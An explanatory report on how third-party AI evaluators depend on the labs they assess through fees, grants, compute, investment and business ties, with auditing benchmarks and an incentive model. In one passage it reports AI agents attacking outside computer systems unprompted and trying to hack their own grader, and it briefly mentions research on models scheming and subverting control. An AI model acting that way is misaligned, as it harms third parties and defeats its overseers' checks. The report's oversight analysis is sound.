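# Revenue dependence of third-party AI evaluators on the labs they assess

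## Who evaluates frontier AI models and why their funding matters

Third-party AI evaluators are organisations that test an AI company's models or review its safety practices from outside the company. The companies they assess, called "labs" here, develop frontier models, which are the most capable current general-purpose AI systems. The best-known labs are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Evaluators range from nonprofits with a few dozen staff to government institutes and large consultancies, and some of them earn money from the labs they assess.

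If losing one lab's business would seriously harm an evaluator, the evaluator has a financial reason to keep that lab content. Auditors would recognise this as revenue dependence. Accountants have formal rules about it because companies normally pay the firms that audit their books, but AI evaluators have only just begun to write their own rules.

### What an evaluation produces and who uses it

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses "evaluation" for any activity that measures or analyses the properties of an AI system or of the organisation running it. The paper surveys the field and proposes reforms, and several of its authors work for evaluators, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce. Most evaluations that draw on a lab's non-public information concern a fairly short list of dangers. The evaluator gets access to a model, ideally before release, and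 tries to find out whether it could help someone build a biological weapon or attack a computer network, or whether it tends to deceive people. The evaluator then reports its findings in writing and explains, in varying detail, how it reached them.

The public usually learns of that finding from a system card, the document in which a lab describes a model's behaviour and risks. Because the lab writes the system card, it decides how much of the outside work to report. Brundage and colleagues found that system cards often mention third-party evaluators only in general terms and leave out most of the method. Google DeepMind, for instance, frequently refers to outside assessment without naming the assessors, so readers can't check whether they were independent.

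Some evaluators also publish their own reports, which contain more detail, though the lab may still influence what appears. METR disclosed in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could still share its highest-level conclusions about risk.

Labs are the most immediate users of evaluations, which they rely on to decide whether to release a model and with what safeguards. Pre-release tests by the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, both government bodies, found safety problems that developers then fixed, according to Brundage and colleagues. Other users, such as an agency buying a model or an insurer pricing its risks, can't see inside the lab. For them, the paper mostly describes what good audits would make possible rather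 than an established practice. Labs that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI must undergo independent external evaluation, at least where they can find qualified assessors, and complying with the code gives them a presumption of conformity with the EU's AI Act.

### Testing a model, reviewing a report, auditing a company

An evaluation is different from an audit, though journalists tend to use the terms interchangeably. An evaluator's independence matters more when its name is used to support a stronger claim.

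Testing a model is the narrowest job. Most evaluators receive only what Brundage and colleagues call black-box access, which means they send the model inputs and study the outputs. They rarely get more than a few weeks, and often only days. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) contains the main objections to relying on such tests. Until recently, evaluators often saw only the final version of a model, shortly before its public release, but some of the worst risks may arise earlier, while the lab is using the model internally. Many risks also depend on the lab's monitoring and procedures, which nobody can observe by querying a model. Apollo is an evaluator and was positioning itself for embedded work when it published the paper, so it had an interest in the conclusion, but the argument doesn't depend on that interest and others had made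 it before.

In a risk-report review, the evaluator examines the lab's written argument about how dangerous its models are. These reviews vary widely in depth. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked solely from Anthropic's internal report and called their review relatively lightweight. For an earlier review, in 2025, METR also received internal documents, written answers to its questions and interviews with key employees. Reviewers can disagree with part of the lab's argument. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers agreed that catastrophic risk from the models in use in mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

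An audit is broader and more formal. Brundage and colleagues define it as a systematic, evidence-based process in which a qualified party examines an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims to give assurance that its statements are accurate or that it meets a standard. For a lab, that would include security, internal uses of AI and the way managers make safety decisions. They wrote that frontier AI auditing in their full sense did not yet exist at the end of 2025, although they counted METR's 2025 review of an Anthropic risk report among the first audits at the lowest of their four levels of assurance. Even specialists therefore use the word somewhat loosely. METR came closer to examining whole companies in a pilot in early 2026. *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covers the risks from AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

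In 2023, METR's staff, then a team at the nonprofit Alignment Research Center (ARC), tested early versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude, and many people took this for an audit. METR corrected them in a 2024 post, *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, explaining that the work had consisted of informal pilots or research collaborations under non-disclosure agreements. METR had no right or duty to tell anyone outside the labs what it found, and there was no formal expectation that the findings would affect a release. Its access was also too limited for an audit. OpenAI's system card for GPT-4, which the post quotes, records that ARC could not fine-tune the model (train it further for particular tasks) and never had the version that OpenAI eventually released.

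### The evaluators

Nonprofits are the most visible part of the field. METR studies whether models can act autonomously and how much they speed up AI research, SecureBio assesses biological risks, and Transluce specialises in evaluations that examine models' internal workings. Start-ups such as Irregular and Gray Swan test security and the robustness of safeguards. Consultancies also do evaluations. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) names Accenture alongside METR and SecureBio, and *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that Booz Allen, a defence and technology contractor, evaluates AI systems for its clients. Governments have their own institutes. The British one is the largest of those whose staffing is public.

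In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues estimated that the nonprofits and government-backed institutes had perhaps only a few hundred full-time employees working specifically on frontier AI. They put METR at 21 to 50 staff and Apollo Research at 15 to 20. The UK institute reported more than 100 technical staff and £66 million in annual funding. The headcount estimate is rough and excludes the consultancies and conventional security auditors. It is probably also out of date, since METR alone announced about $71 million in new funding commitments in August 2026.

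An accounting firm can spread its income over hundreds of companies, but only a handful of labs work at the frontier. An evaluator that relies on fees from those labs will find it hard to avoid depending on one or two of them, unless it also sells other services or works for companies further from the frontier.

### From pilots to embedded evaluators

For two years after the 2023 pilots, outside evaluation grew mainly through one-to-one agreements between labs and evaluators. Governments also took part, and in 2024 several formed an international network of AI safety institutes. Private evaluators organised later, in December 2025, when eight organisations, including METR, Transluce, SecureBio and the research institute RAND, founded the AI Evaluator Forum to agree on shared standards. Its first standard, AEF-1, sets minimum operating conditions for independent evaluations, including disclosure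 of an evaluator's financial dependence.

An incident in the summer of 2026 changed the pace. A swarm of OpenAI's AI agents attacked computer systems without being asked to, including those of the AI company Hugging Face, and tried to hack the program grading their work. METR investigated the incident. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive responded with *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), an essay arguing that labs should slow the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work could keep up. As a first step, he proposed that every lab admit embedded evaluators, outsiders who work within the company with ongoing access close to an employee's. They would check that the lab keeps its safety commitments and report incidents. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for the other labs, as *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (Nolan, 2026) reported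 the same day.

Amodei compared these evaluators to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. The comparison fits their daily access better than their independence. A bank can't remove a supervisor, who answers to a public authority, but an embedded evaluator works inside a lab because the lab has agreed to it.

Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, pledged the same employee-level access, also on 12 September. Leaders of other large AI companies joined the wider call (Gibson, 2026, *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments*). On 29 September, President Trump and six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The signatories pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. The accord is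 not legally binding, and Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up part of its terms as telling the companies to police themselves.

The first embedded evaluators arrived within weeks. Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praised the choice of partners but judged that the terms fell short of Altman's September pledge. NPR (2026), in *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, also described the pilot as much more restrictive than Altman had promised.

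California and dozens of countries were seeking mandatory AI audits, according to News From The States' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026). Requiring outside audits would create far more work for evaluators, and that work would need funding.

### The lab-pays model and the other ties

Under the lab-pays model, a lab chooses and pays its own evaluator. Writers on auditing call this "auditee pays". The model is common in AI but not universal. Brundage and colleagues describe assessment organisations as funded by a mixture of philanthropy and payments from labs.

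Participation is mostly voluntary, so an evaluation takes place when a lab wants one, and the lab tends to pay for it. An outsider cannot easily commission the work instead, because only the lab can provide access to an unreleased model, its internal records or its engineers. The lab and the evaluator therefore settle scope, access and publication in a private contract, and the lab has most of the bargaining power. Henry Papadatos, who directs the nonprofit SaferAI, told Curi that the companies' transparency efforts were good but rested only on their goodwill, which he thought insufficient.

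Evaluators who compete for contracts from the labs they judge may come to favour findings that win the next contract, perhaps without noticing it. A flat fee doesn't remove the problem, because an evaluator can still expect to lose future work over a harsh report. Brundage and colleagues see a significant risk of "rubber stamping" and point to financial auditing before the 2008 crisis. These incentives and the history of another industry make softened findings plausible, but they don't show that any particular AI evaluator has softened its findings.

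Evaluators also depend on labs for more than money. Access to models may matter as much, because an evaluator has little to evaluate without it and needs the lab's cooperation again for the next model. Labs can also provide non-cash support that a record of payments would omit. At the time of its early pilots, for example, METR received compute credits (free use of computing power) from labs to support its research.

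Career and personal ties between labs and evaluators are harder to measure than funding. People move between the two, and many of the best-qualified experts hold shares in a lab. Curi reported that some White House officials and AI executives considered existing evaluators too close to the leading companies. METR says it takes no funding from frontier labs, yet one of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face incident is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. A METR spokesperson said he joined after the investigation ended. An Anthropic employee had also recently left to work at METR. People at the labs responded that the research community has always been small and that former lab staff are well suited to judge what models can do. That is probably true, and banning all such ties would exclude much of the available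 expertise.

Anthropic defines independence as holding no equity in the lab and not depending on it financially or operationally. An evaluator can meet the financial part by refusing the lab's money, but the operational part is much harder to meet when its work depends on the lab's models, records and staff.

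## Tracing and measuring an evaluator's dependence

The first step in finding out whether an evaluator depends on a lab is to list everything of value the lab gives it, including things that never appear on an invoice. Anyone who skips this step will probably count only the fees. The next step is to compare the total with the evaluator's other income and ask what would happen if the lab stopped providing these things. Brundage and colleagues say an independent evaluator's access and finances should stay secure whatever it finds.

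### Five channels from lab to evaluator

| Channel | What the evaluator receives | Where to look for it |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation fees | Payment for testing a model or reviewing a report | Revenue from the lab |
| Grants | Money for research or running costs | Donations or grant income |
| In-kind support | Free model access, tokens, compute, equipment or office space | Often nowhere, unless the evaluator puts a price on it |
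| Investment | Cash in return for shares | The list of shareholders, not revenue |
| Other sales | Payment for consulting, software or joint products | Revenue, often in another department |

Money can also come indirectly, through a foundation the lab controls or an investment fund it helps to run, so the list should cover affiliates of both the lab and the evaluator. It should also go back a few years and include contracts still under negotiation, because a large contract an evaluator hopes to win may matter more to it than a small one it has finished.

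In-kind support is the hardest form of support to price because, while compute and tokens have list prices, early access to an unreleased model doesn't. Such support can be worth a lot to evaluators, who generally have a fraction of a lab's computing budget and can face very low query limits, according to Brundage and colleagues. It seems reasonable to separate support that a particular evaluation requires from support the evaluator can use for its own purposes. Access to a model for a test lets the evaluator do the job, while credits that pay for its other research, like those METR received in its early days, are closer to a grant.

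Besides the five ties, an evaluator may also be the lab's customer. The money then flows to the lab, but an evaluator that has built its own business on the lab's product can still lose a great deal if the relationship deteriorates.

### Accenture at Anthropic

The consultancy Accenture has several of these ties at once. Anthropic announced in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (18 September 2026) that Accenture would evaluate and red-team Anthropic's models (attack them to find weaknesses), assess their alignment and test their safeguards. Anthropic will pay for the work directly. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that the lab would prefer pooled or government funding, but that neither exists yet.

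Each company also expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for this kind of evaluation, an average of at least $200 million a year each. This is an expected investment, not a fee, and Anthropic's $1 billion need not all go to Accenture.

Accenture and Anthropic were already business partners. In December 2025, Anthropic announced that they were forming a joint business group and that about 30,000 Accenture staff would receive training on Claude, Anthropic's AI model (Anthropic, 2025). In March 2026, Accenture launched Cyber.AI, a security product that runs on Claude (Accenture, 2026). According to Stanciuc, Accenture also has the largest deployment of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Accenture therefore earns evaluation fees from Anthropic, uses Anthropic's products heavily and sells services that depend on them.

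Which part of Accenture one looks at partly determines whether this amounts to revenue dependence. Accenture takes in tens of billions of dollars a year. Even if Anthropic paid it $200 million a year in fees, which goes well beyond what the companies announced, that would be less than 1% of its revenue. By that measure, Accenture is probably one of the least dependent evaluators in the field.

The team leading the work, though, belongs to Faculty, a British AI company that Accenture finished acquiring in March (Accenture, 2026). Faculty had more than 400 professionals when Accenture announced the deal in January (Accenture, 2026). A fee of $200 million a year would be $500,000 for each of 400 people, enough to make Anthropic the unit's dominant client. The real fee could be far smaller. Still, even a trivial share of the whole company's revenue can determine the budget and jobs of the team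 that earns it. The international code of ethics for accountants warns of this problem when a client supplies a large part of the revenue of a single partner or office.

Accenture's other business with Anthropic may matter more than the fee. A damaging report on Claude would make it harder for Accenture to sell services built on Claude, even if Anthropic paid the evaluators a fixed sum and never complained. Anthropic presents Accenture's experience with business users as an advantage, and Accenture does have good reason to learn about Claude's faults early, since it installs the model in its clients' systems. But this gives Accenture more reason to find faults than to publish them.

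Accenture does have alternatives to Anthropic, since it had announced a similar partnership with OpenAI a few days before the December deal, as Constellation Research noted in *Anthropic, OpenAI look to Accenture for partner scale* (2025). Anthropic would also be hurt by falling out with a firm that brings Claude to large companies. Accenture therefore has more bargaining power than a small nonprofit. But both companies gain when customers trust Claude, which is an awkward position for an evaluator.

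### Goodfire, between OpenAI and Anthropic

Investment needs its own line in the list because it can create a conflict of interest without adding to revenue. OpenAI named Goodfire, a start-up that studies the internal workings of AI models, as one of four outside assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. About a year and a half earlier, in April 2025, Goodfire had raised $50 million from investors including Anthropic (*Announcing Our $50M Series A to Advance AI Interpretability Research*).

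Anthropic's tie to Goodfire began before it invested directly. Menlo Ventures led Goodfire's $50M Series A and had first backed the company through its Anthology Fund, which it leads jointly with Anthropic. *Leading Goodfire’s $50M Series A to Interpret How AI Models Think*, Menlo's announcement of the round, describes Anthropic's stake as its first direct investment in another company. The Menlo investor who wrote the announcement also joined Goodfire's board.

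It's unclear whether Anthropic still owns its shares in Goodfire. Goodfire later raised another $150 million at a valuation of $1.25 billion, and Anthropic isn't among the investors it named in *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI*. That list ends with "and others", so Anthropic may have taken part. Even if it didn't, an early investor who sits out a later round normally keeps its existing shares. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) is careful in its criticism, saying that the public announcements establish the investment and the assessment agreement, but not whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire.

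This conflict differs from Accenture's because the investor, Anthropic, competes with the lab under assessment, OpenAI. Anthropic could gain from a harsh report on OpenAI. If Goodfire ever assessed Anthropic, the same shareholding would give Goodfire a reason to be lenient. Nothing public suggests that Anthropic has tried to influence Goodfire's work in either direction.

Bak-Coleman points to a rule in medicine for such cases. The American Heart Association and the American College of Cardiology treat a guideline panellist's tie to a company as relevant if the company makes a competing drug or device. The panellist may join the discussion but can't vote on the affected recommendations. AEF-1, the evaluators' own standard, would require Goodfire to disclose any stake Anthropic still holds in it but would not rule out the assessment because of that stake.

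### Other specialist evaluators

For most specialist evaluators, it is easier to find out which labs they work with than how much they earn from that work, because their contracts with labs are usually confidential.

Apollo Research has a long-running relationship with OpenAI. In *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo announced that six of its staff would spend four months inside OpenAI, investigating whether models try to subvert the methods meant to align and control them. The two had already worked together on several studies, including one that tested OpenAI's training against scheming, in which a model secretly pursues its own aims. Apollo also offers a product called Watcher.

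*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a shorter assignment, in which Transluce staff will spend six weeks on site reviewing OpenAI's own alignment evaluations. Transluce also has a product, Docent, for analysing the behaviour of AI agents, and it maintains a policy on independence and transparency.

Products like these can reduce an evaluator's dependence on labs if banks and software companies buy them, because no lab controls that income. If the labs are the main buyers, the products can increase that dependence, and a reader who looked only at evaluation fees would miss the revenue.

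SecureBio works with Anthropic. Gray Swan and Irregular are start-ups, so they may have investors as well as customers to check. When an evaluator tests a lab's model, the lab may pay all, part or none of the cost, so a client list alone can't show whether any of these five organisations is dependent on the labs it assesses.

Anyone measuring an evaluator's dependence on labs, such as a government agency choosing an evaluator, should ask for the evaluator's total income in its last full year, how much of that came from each lab and its affiliates, an estimate of in-kind support, and its cash reserves. Published accounts give only some of this. American nonprofits file an annual tax return, Form 990, that separates donations from income earned by providing services, but the public version doesn't have to identify the donors or break down service income by customer. Private companies often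 publish even less.

### A map of who funds evaluations

The public record can still reveal patterns across the field. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, a paper at the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, matched each of the 519 evaluations cited in 75 public system cards to the organisation that carried it out and that organisation's funders.

Labs ran 68% of these evaluations themselves, or about 353, which leaves roughly 166, a little over two per system card. The same outside evaluators appeared in several labs' cards, and some received money from labs they helped to evaluate. This is the best evidence so far that the conflict of interest exists across the field, not only in a few well-publicised deals.

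The money also came from a small set of recurring philanthropic, corporate and government sources. Some repetition would occur by chance in a small field, so the researchers compared the actual funding with a random allocation and found that it was significantly more concentrated. Evaluators that look separate may therefore share a backer, and if that backer withdrew, outside testing of several labs could suffer at once.

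The map records links but not amounts, so a lab that supplies 2% of an evaluator's income and a lab that supplies 90% would both count as funders. The results therefore can't show how many evaluators depend on a lab so heavily that they couldn't afford to lose it. Labs also choose what goes into their system cards, so a card may cite ten small tests by one evaluator and leave out a long investigation by another.

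The researchers could map only the funding that evaluators and funders had disclosed. An undisclosed payment from a lab looks the same as no payment, so the map probably understates how often labs fund their evaluators. It could overstate or understate how concentrated the funding is. Large foundations tend to publicise their grants, and if small donors and commercial clients are less visible, the funding will look more concentrated than it is. The researchers concluded that the field needs more transparency, a wider base of funders and stronger institutions to connect funders with evaluators.

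### How large a share is too large

In financial auditing, a client is material if its share of the auditor's income is large enough to make a reasonable observer doubt the auditor's independence. The usual benchmarks are 15% and 10%.

The 15% figure comes from the international code of ethics for accountants. If a listed company or similar client supplies more than 15% of an audit firm's total fees for two years running, the firm has to tell the client's board and consider whether an outside accountant should review the audit before it is issued. If this goes on for five years, the firm must normally give up the audit. Under stricter British rules, a firm may not audit a listed company whose fees it expects to regularly exceed 10% of the firm's income, and for unlisted companies the limit is 15%. These limits are conventions, not measured points at which an auditor's judgement starts to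 fail.

Brundage and colleagues argue that frontier AI may need a higher benchmark, and simple arithmetic shows why. If four labs supply all of an evaluator's income in equal shares, each supplies 25%. To bring each lab's share down to 15%, the evaluator must get 40% of its income from other sources. To reach 10%, it must get 60% from them. With *n* equal clients and a limit of *t* per client, the share of income that must come from other sources is 1 − *n* × *t*.

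| Equal lab clients | Share of each with no other income | Other income needed for 15% | Other income needed for 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 70% | 80% |
| 3 | 33% | 55% | 70% |
| 4 | 25% | 40% | 60% |
| 6 | 17% | 10% | 40% |
| 10 | 10% | none | none |

Suppose four labs each pay the evaluator $1.5 million a year, for a total of $6 million. The evaluator would need another $4 million from other sources to meet the 15% limit, or $9 million to meet the 10% limit, which is one and a half times what it earns from the labs.

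Labs rarely pay equal fees, which makes the limits harder to meet. If one of the four labs supplies half of all lab fees, the evaluator needs 70% of its income from sources other than labs to bring that lab's share of total income down to 15%, and 80% to bring it down to 10%. Few specialists could manage this without large donations or a successful product.

The practical case for a higher limit is that a strict one could drive out the small organisations with the most expertise and leave the work to big consultancies, which pass easily because they sell so many other things. Accenture's position shows that a firm can pass and still have conflicts. The case against a higher limit is that dependence is just as harmful when a shortage of clients makes it more common. An evaluator that gets 25% of its income from one lab has as much to lose as an accounting firm that gets 25% from one client.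 One compromise, following the international code, would be to let an evaluator above the limit continue for a fixed period, provided that it disclosed the share and someone independent reviewed its work.

### What a client share leaves out

A lab's share of an evaluator's revenue leaves out support that isn't recorded as revenue. If an evaluator has an income of $10 million and one lab pays $1 million of it, the lab's share is 10%, which meets the stricter of the two British limits. If the lab also gives the evaluator compute worth $1 million, it supplies $2 million out of $11 million, or 18%, which exceeds both limits. Anthropic's investment in Goodfire wouldn't count toward its share of Goodfire's revenue either.

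The share of income that comes from one client also doesn't show how long an evaluator could survive without that client. Two evaluators might each spend $10 million a year and get 15% of their income, $1.5 million, from the same lab. If the first has $3 million in reserve, it could cover the loss of that income for two years while it looked for other work. If the second has $300,000, its reserve would last about ten weeks, and it would probably have to cut staff at once. Only the first could easily risk angering the lab, even though both get the same share of their income from it.

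The limits also treat the loss of each client as a separate event, but labs might well react alike. One lab might drop an evaluator over a harsh report and others might then avoid it, or they might all cut outside testing when money gets tight. An evaluator that gets 15% of its income from each of four labs would pass the international test but lose 60% of its income if all four left.

A formula from survey sampling gives a rough estimate of how much protection an evaluator gets from having several clients. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) uses it to calculate how many independent opinions a panel of similar AI reviewers is worth, and the same calculation works for clients. If *n* clients are equally likely to leave and the correlation between any two departures is ρ, they spread the risk only as well as *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ) independent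 clients would. Four clients are worth four independent ones if the correlation is zero, but only 4 / 2.5, or 1.6, if it is 0.5, a value chosen for illustration. Rivalry between labs limits this correlation, since a lab might be happy to hire an evaluator that had embarrassed a competitor.

Income from outside the labs also needs to be examined. Donations lower the share of an evaluator's revenue that comes from each lab, but a donor may own stock in one of the labs.

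### Grading who appoints and pays the evaluator

Ghanem and Al-Bander propose a measure that doesn't rely on percentages. Their paper is mainly about auditing AI agents that companies use for tasks such as checking invoices, but the part on money applies to any audit. They start by drawing up a chart of who pays, hosts and can give instructions to each party, which an outsider can check against contracts and payment records. They then grade the auditor's independence from 0 to 3:

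- 0: The system or the people who run it review their own work.
- 1: A second team in the same organisation does the review and reports to the same managers.
- 2: A separate organisation does it, but the company under audit hires and pays that organisation.
- 3: A third party, such as a regulator or an insurer, appoints and pays the auditor, who has enforceable rights of access.

The lab-pays model and Accenture's work for Anthropic both get a 2. METR is harder to grade because it takes no money from labs, which rules out grade 2, but works inside a lab at the lab's invitation, which rules out grade 3. A government institute would be hard to grade for the same reason if it could test models only with the lab's consent. Grade 3 combines conditions on appointment, payment and access, and AI evaluators often meet one without the others.

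This is one of three grades in the proposal. The second covers whether the auditor relies on the same AI models and tools as the system it checks, because systems that share components tend to have the same blind spots. The third measures how hard it would be for the company to tamper with the evidence. The overall grade is the lowest of the three, on the reasoning that a company seeking an undeserved good report needs only one weak point. If evaluators checked Claude using only the same version of Claude with the same tools and safeguards, the overall grade would be 0 no matter who paid them.

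Ghanem and Al-Bander provisionally suggest that audits of safety-critical systems should require grade 3 for appointment and payment. No evaluation under the lab-pays model could meet that requirement. The scale also doesn't account for amounts. A firm that earns 1% of its income from a lab and a firm that earns 90% both get a 2, so a reader also needs to know the share of income that comes from the lab. Nor does the scale cover ties like Goodfire's, where the possible shareholder is a competitor of the lab being assessed.

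In the paper's numerical model, an auditor paid by the company reports 90% of the faults it finds, while one paid by a third party reports all of them. These figures are assumptions, and Ghanem and Al-Bander state that their study isn't an empirical measurement. It is plausible that the company-paid auditor would report fewer faults, but the ten-point gap can't be used to estimate how much a lab's money changes what an evaluator reports.

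## How dependence on a client can change a finding

The incentive to go easy on a client to win future work exists outside AI too. Economists described it in financial auditing around 1980, and psychologists later argued that it also sways people who are trying to be impartial.

### What a future contract is worth

The best-known economic account comes from two 1981 papers by the accounting researcher Linda DeAngelo, including *Auditor size and audit quality*. Simunic and Stein (1986) set out her reasoning in *On the Economics of Product Differentiation in Auditing*. She assumes that the first audit of a new client costs more than later ones because the auditor must learn how the company works. Firms competing for the client therefore accept a loss in the first year and recover it later by charging fees above their costs.

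Suppose the first audit of a client costs the firm $1.2 million and each later one costs $0.8 million. A firm that expects to keep the client for four years can charge $0.9 million a year and break even, ignoring interest. It loses $0.3 million in the first year and earns back $0.1 million in each year after that. If the client leaves after the first year, the firm never recovers its loss, which gives the client bargaining power.

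Simunic and Stein objected that nobody had shown that auditors' costs fall this way. It seems plausible that AI evaluators' costs do, since they have to learn a lab's tools, records and security rules. But even if they don't, an evaluator has an incentive to keep a client whenever the contract is worth more to it than the next best use of its staff. An evaluator that loses a client loses the profit on future work, which is normally less than the fees. A small specialist that can't quickly find other work for its staff may lose close to the full fees.

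### A simple model

Suppose an evaluator finds something the lab would prefer not to see in the report, and can either state it plainly or soften it. Let *V* be the value of future business from the lab, *p_g* the chance that the lab rehires the evaluator after a favourable report, and *p_b* the chance after an adverse one. Stating the finding plainly then costs the evaluator (*p_g* − *p_b*) × *V* on average.

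Softening a finding can also damage the evaluator's reputation. If *R* is the size of that damage and *q* is the chance that someone exposes the softened report, the expected loss is *q* × *R*. The evaluator has a financial reason to soften the finding when (*p_g* − *p_b*) × *V* is larger than *q* × *R*.

Suppose *V* is $3 million, and the chance of being rehired is 0.9 after a favorable report (*p_g*) and 0.5 after an adverse one (*p_b*). An adverse report then has an expected cost of $1.2 million (0.4 × $3 million). If the chance of exposure is 5% and the reputational loss (*R*) is $10 million, softening the report has an expected cost of only $0.5 million. The two costs would be equal if the chance of exposure were 12%. With exposure still at 5%, they would also be equal if *R* rose to $24 million, *V* fell to $1.25 million, or the gap between the two chances of rehiring shrank from 40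 percentage points to about 17.

Remedies for dependence mostly work on one of these terms:

| Term | Remedies that change it | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| *p_g* − *p_b* | Long contracts the lab can't end early, compulsory rotation, appointment by a third party | The lab has less power to reward or punish a report with the next contract |
| *V* | Limits on one client's share of income, donations, bans on selling the lab other services | The evaluator has less to lose |
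| *q* | Rights to publish, better access to records, a second reviewer | Others are more likely to notice a softened report |
| *R* | Legal liability, accreditation that a regulator can revoke | Exposure costs the evaluator more |

A remedy that improves one term can worsen another. For example, a right to publish raises the chance of exposure, but it also makes an adverse report more embarrassing for the lab, which may then be less willing to rehire the evaluator.

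The model leaves out honesty. Plenty of people would state the finding plainly even if it left them $700,000 worse off, so the figures measure how strong the pressure is but can't predict how often evaluators give in to it.

### Flat fees and unpaid work

In the model, a flat fee does not change the pressure on the evaluator, because the evaluator receives the same fee whatever it finds. A flat fee is still much better than a contingent payment, which would add a direct reward for a favourable finding.

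An evaluator that works for free can face the same pressure, because *V* can include access to the lab's next models. Brundage and colleagues warn that evaluators may feel implicit pressure to avoid findings that could endanger that access. Future access can help an evaluator raise money and recruit, because donors may support it and researchers may join it for its ability to test unreleased models.

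Suppose the evaluator in the example takes no fees, but losing access would cost it $2 million in grants and research. An adverse report then costs it 0.4 × $2 million = $0.8 million. This is less than before, but still more than the $0.5 million cost of softening. Refusing fees reduces the pressure, but the evaluator escapes it only if the lab can't withdraw access over a finding. The same applies to a government institute that tests models with the lab's consent.

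### Bias in honest people

Psychologists who study auditing think that auditors rarely calculate what a softened report would earn them. In *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (2006), Moore, Tetlock and colleagues argued that deliberate corruption is probably the exception and unconscious bias far more common. People with a stake in a conclusion look for evidence that supports it and examine contrary evidence more critically, usually without noticing. MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Impossibility of Auditor Independence* had made a similar case in 1997, without accusing auditors of corruption.

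*Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* (Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman, 2010) describes an experiment in which 139 auditors from one of the four largest accounting firms reviewed five cases that accounting rules didn't clearly settle. The researchers told half the auditors that the company had hired them and the other half that they were working for an outside investor. Auditors who imagined working for the company approved its accounts 29% of the time, compared with 21% for the others.

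The study involved no real client or fee, and the consent form told the auditors that the study was about independence and bias, which probably made them more careful. The difference between the groups still appeared, but it was only just statistically significant. When the auditors gave their own valuations, the difference was not significant.

In a second experiment, 112 people played buyers and sellers of a company, or their agents. After advising their clients, the agents privately estimated the company's value. They were offered a bonus for coming close to an expert panel's valuation, which was $14 million. Sellers' agents valued the company at $17.6 million on average, and buyers' agents at $9.8 million. The buyers' agents believed their role had lowered their valuations by about $130,000, but their average was $4.2 million below the panel's figure.

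Some agents received a flat fee, some a share of their client's gains, and some only a small payment and the hope of more business from the client. The form of payment had no significant effect on the private valuations, but with only 56 agents in six groups, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate one. In a third experiment, every agent received a flat fee and the bias appeared again. Having a client may therefore be enough to sway someone's judgement, however they are paid.

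Bias can also build up over time. Moore, Tetlock and colleagues describe an auditor who lets a borderline practice pass one year. The next year the client goes slightly further, and the auditor lets that pass too, because objecting would mean having to explain the earlier decision. By the fourth year, both are hiding what they have done. An AI evaluator could end up in the same position if it accepted a lab's argument that a borderline test result was harmless and the next model then scored slightly higher on the same test.

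Reviews of a lab's own risk report may be especially prone to bias, because people are more willing to endorse someone else's slanted proposal than to make one themselves. If so, having reviewers form their own view before they read the lab's should help. The 2010 experiment with auditors tested this and found no significant benefit, so the precaution is plausible but has little evidence to support it.

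If bias is mostly unconscious, harsher penalties will achieve less than the model predicts. In *The Challenge of Auditor Independence*, Bazerman and Lowenstein told the US Securities and Exchange Commission to eliminate the conflicts of interest rather than try better training or stronger sanctions. They also doubted that disclosure would help, because the public underestimates the bias as much as auditors do.

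The research on accountability that Moore and colleagues reviewed in 2006 suggests that people examine their own reasoning more critically when they must justify it to someone whose expertise they respect and whose opinion they can't guess. A second reviewer whose preference the evaluator doesn't know could therefore reduce even unconscious bias. A distant threat of scandal probably does less, because losing a client reduces revenue immediately, while the scandal may never happen.

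### Pressure that needs no false statement

An evaluator can favour a lab without writing anything untrue, for instance by accepting the scope the lab proposes. A lab worried about how its model behaves during internal use could commission only a test of whether the model helps with biological weapons. The evaluator could test this well and report the results accurately, and readers would still learn nothing about the lab's main worry.

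The length of testing also affects what an evaluator finds. If an evaluator has a 10% chance of finding a particular fault on each day of testing, and the days are independent, it has a 41% chance of finding the fault in five days and an 88% chance in twenty. An evaluator that agrees to five days may therefore miss the fault and truthfully report that it found nothing.

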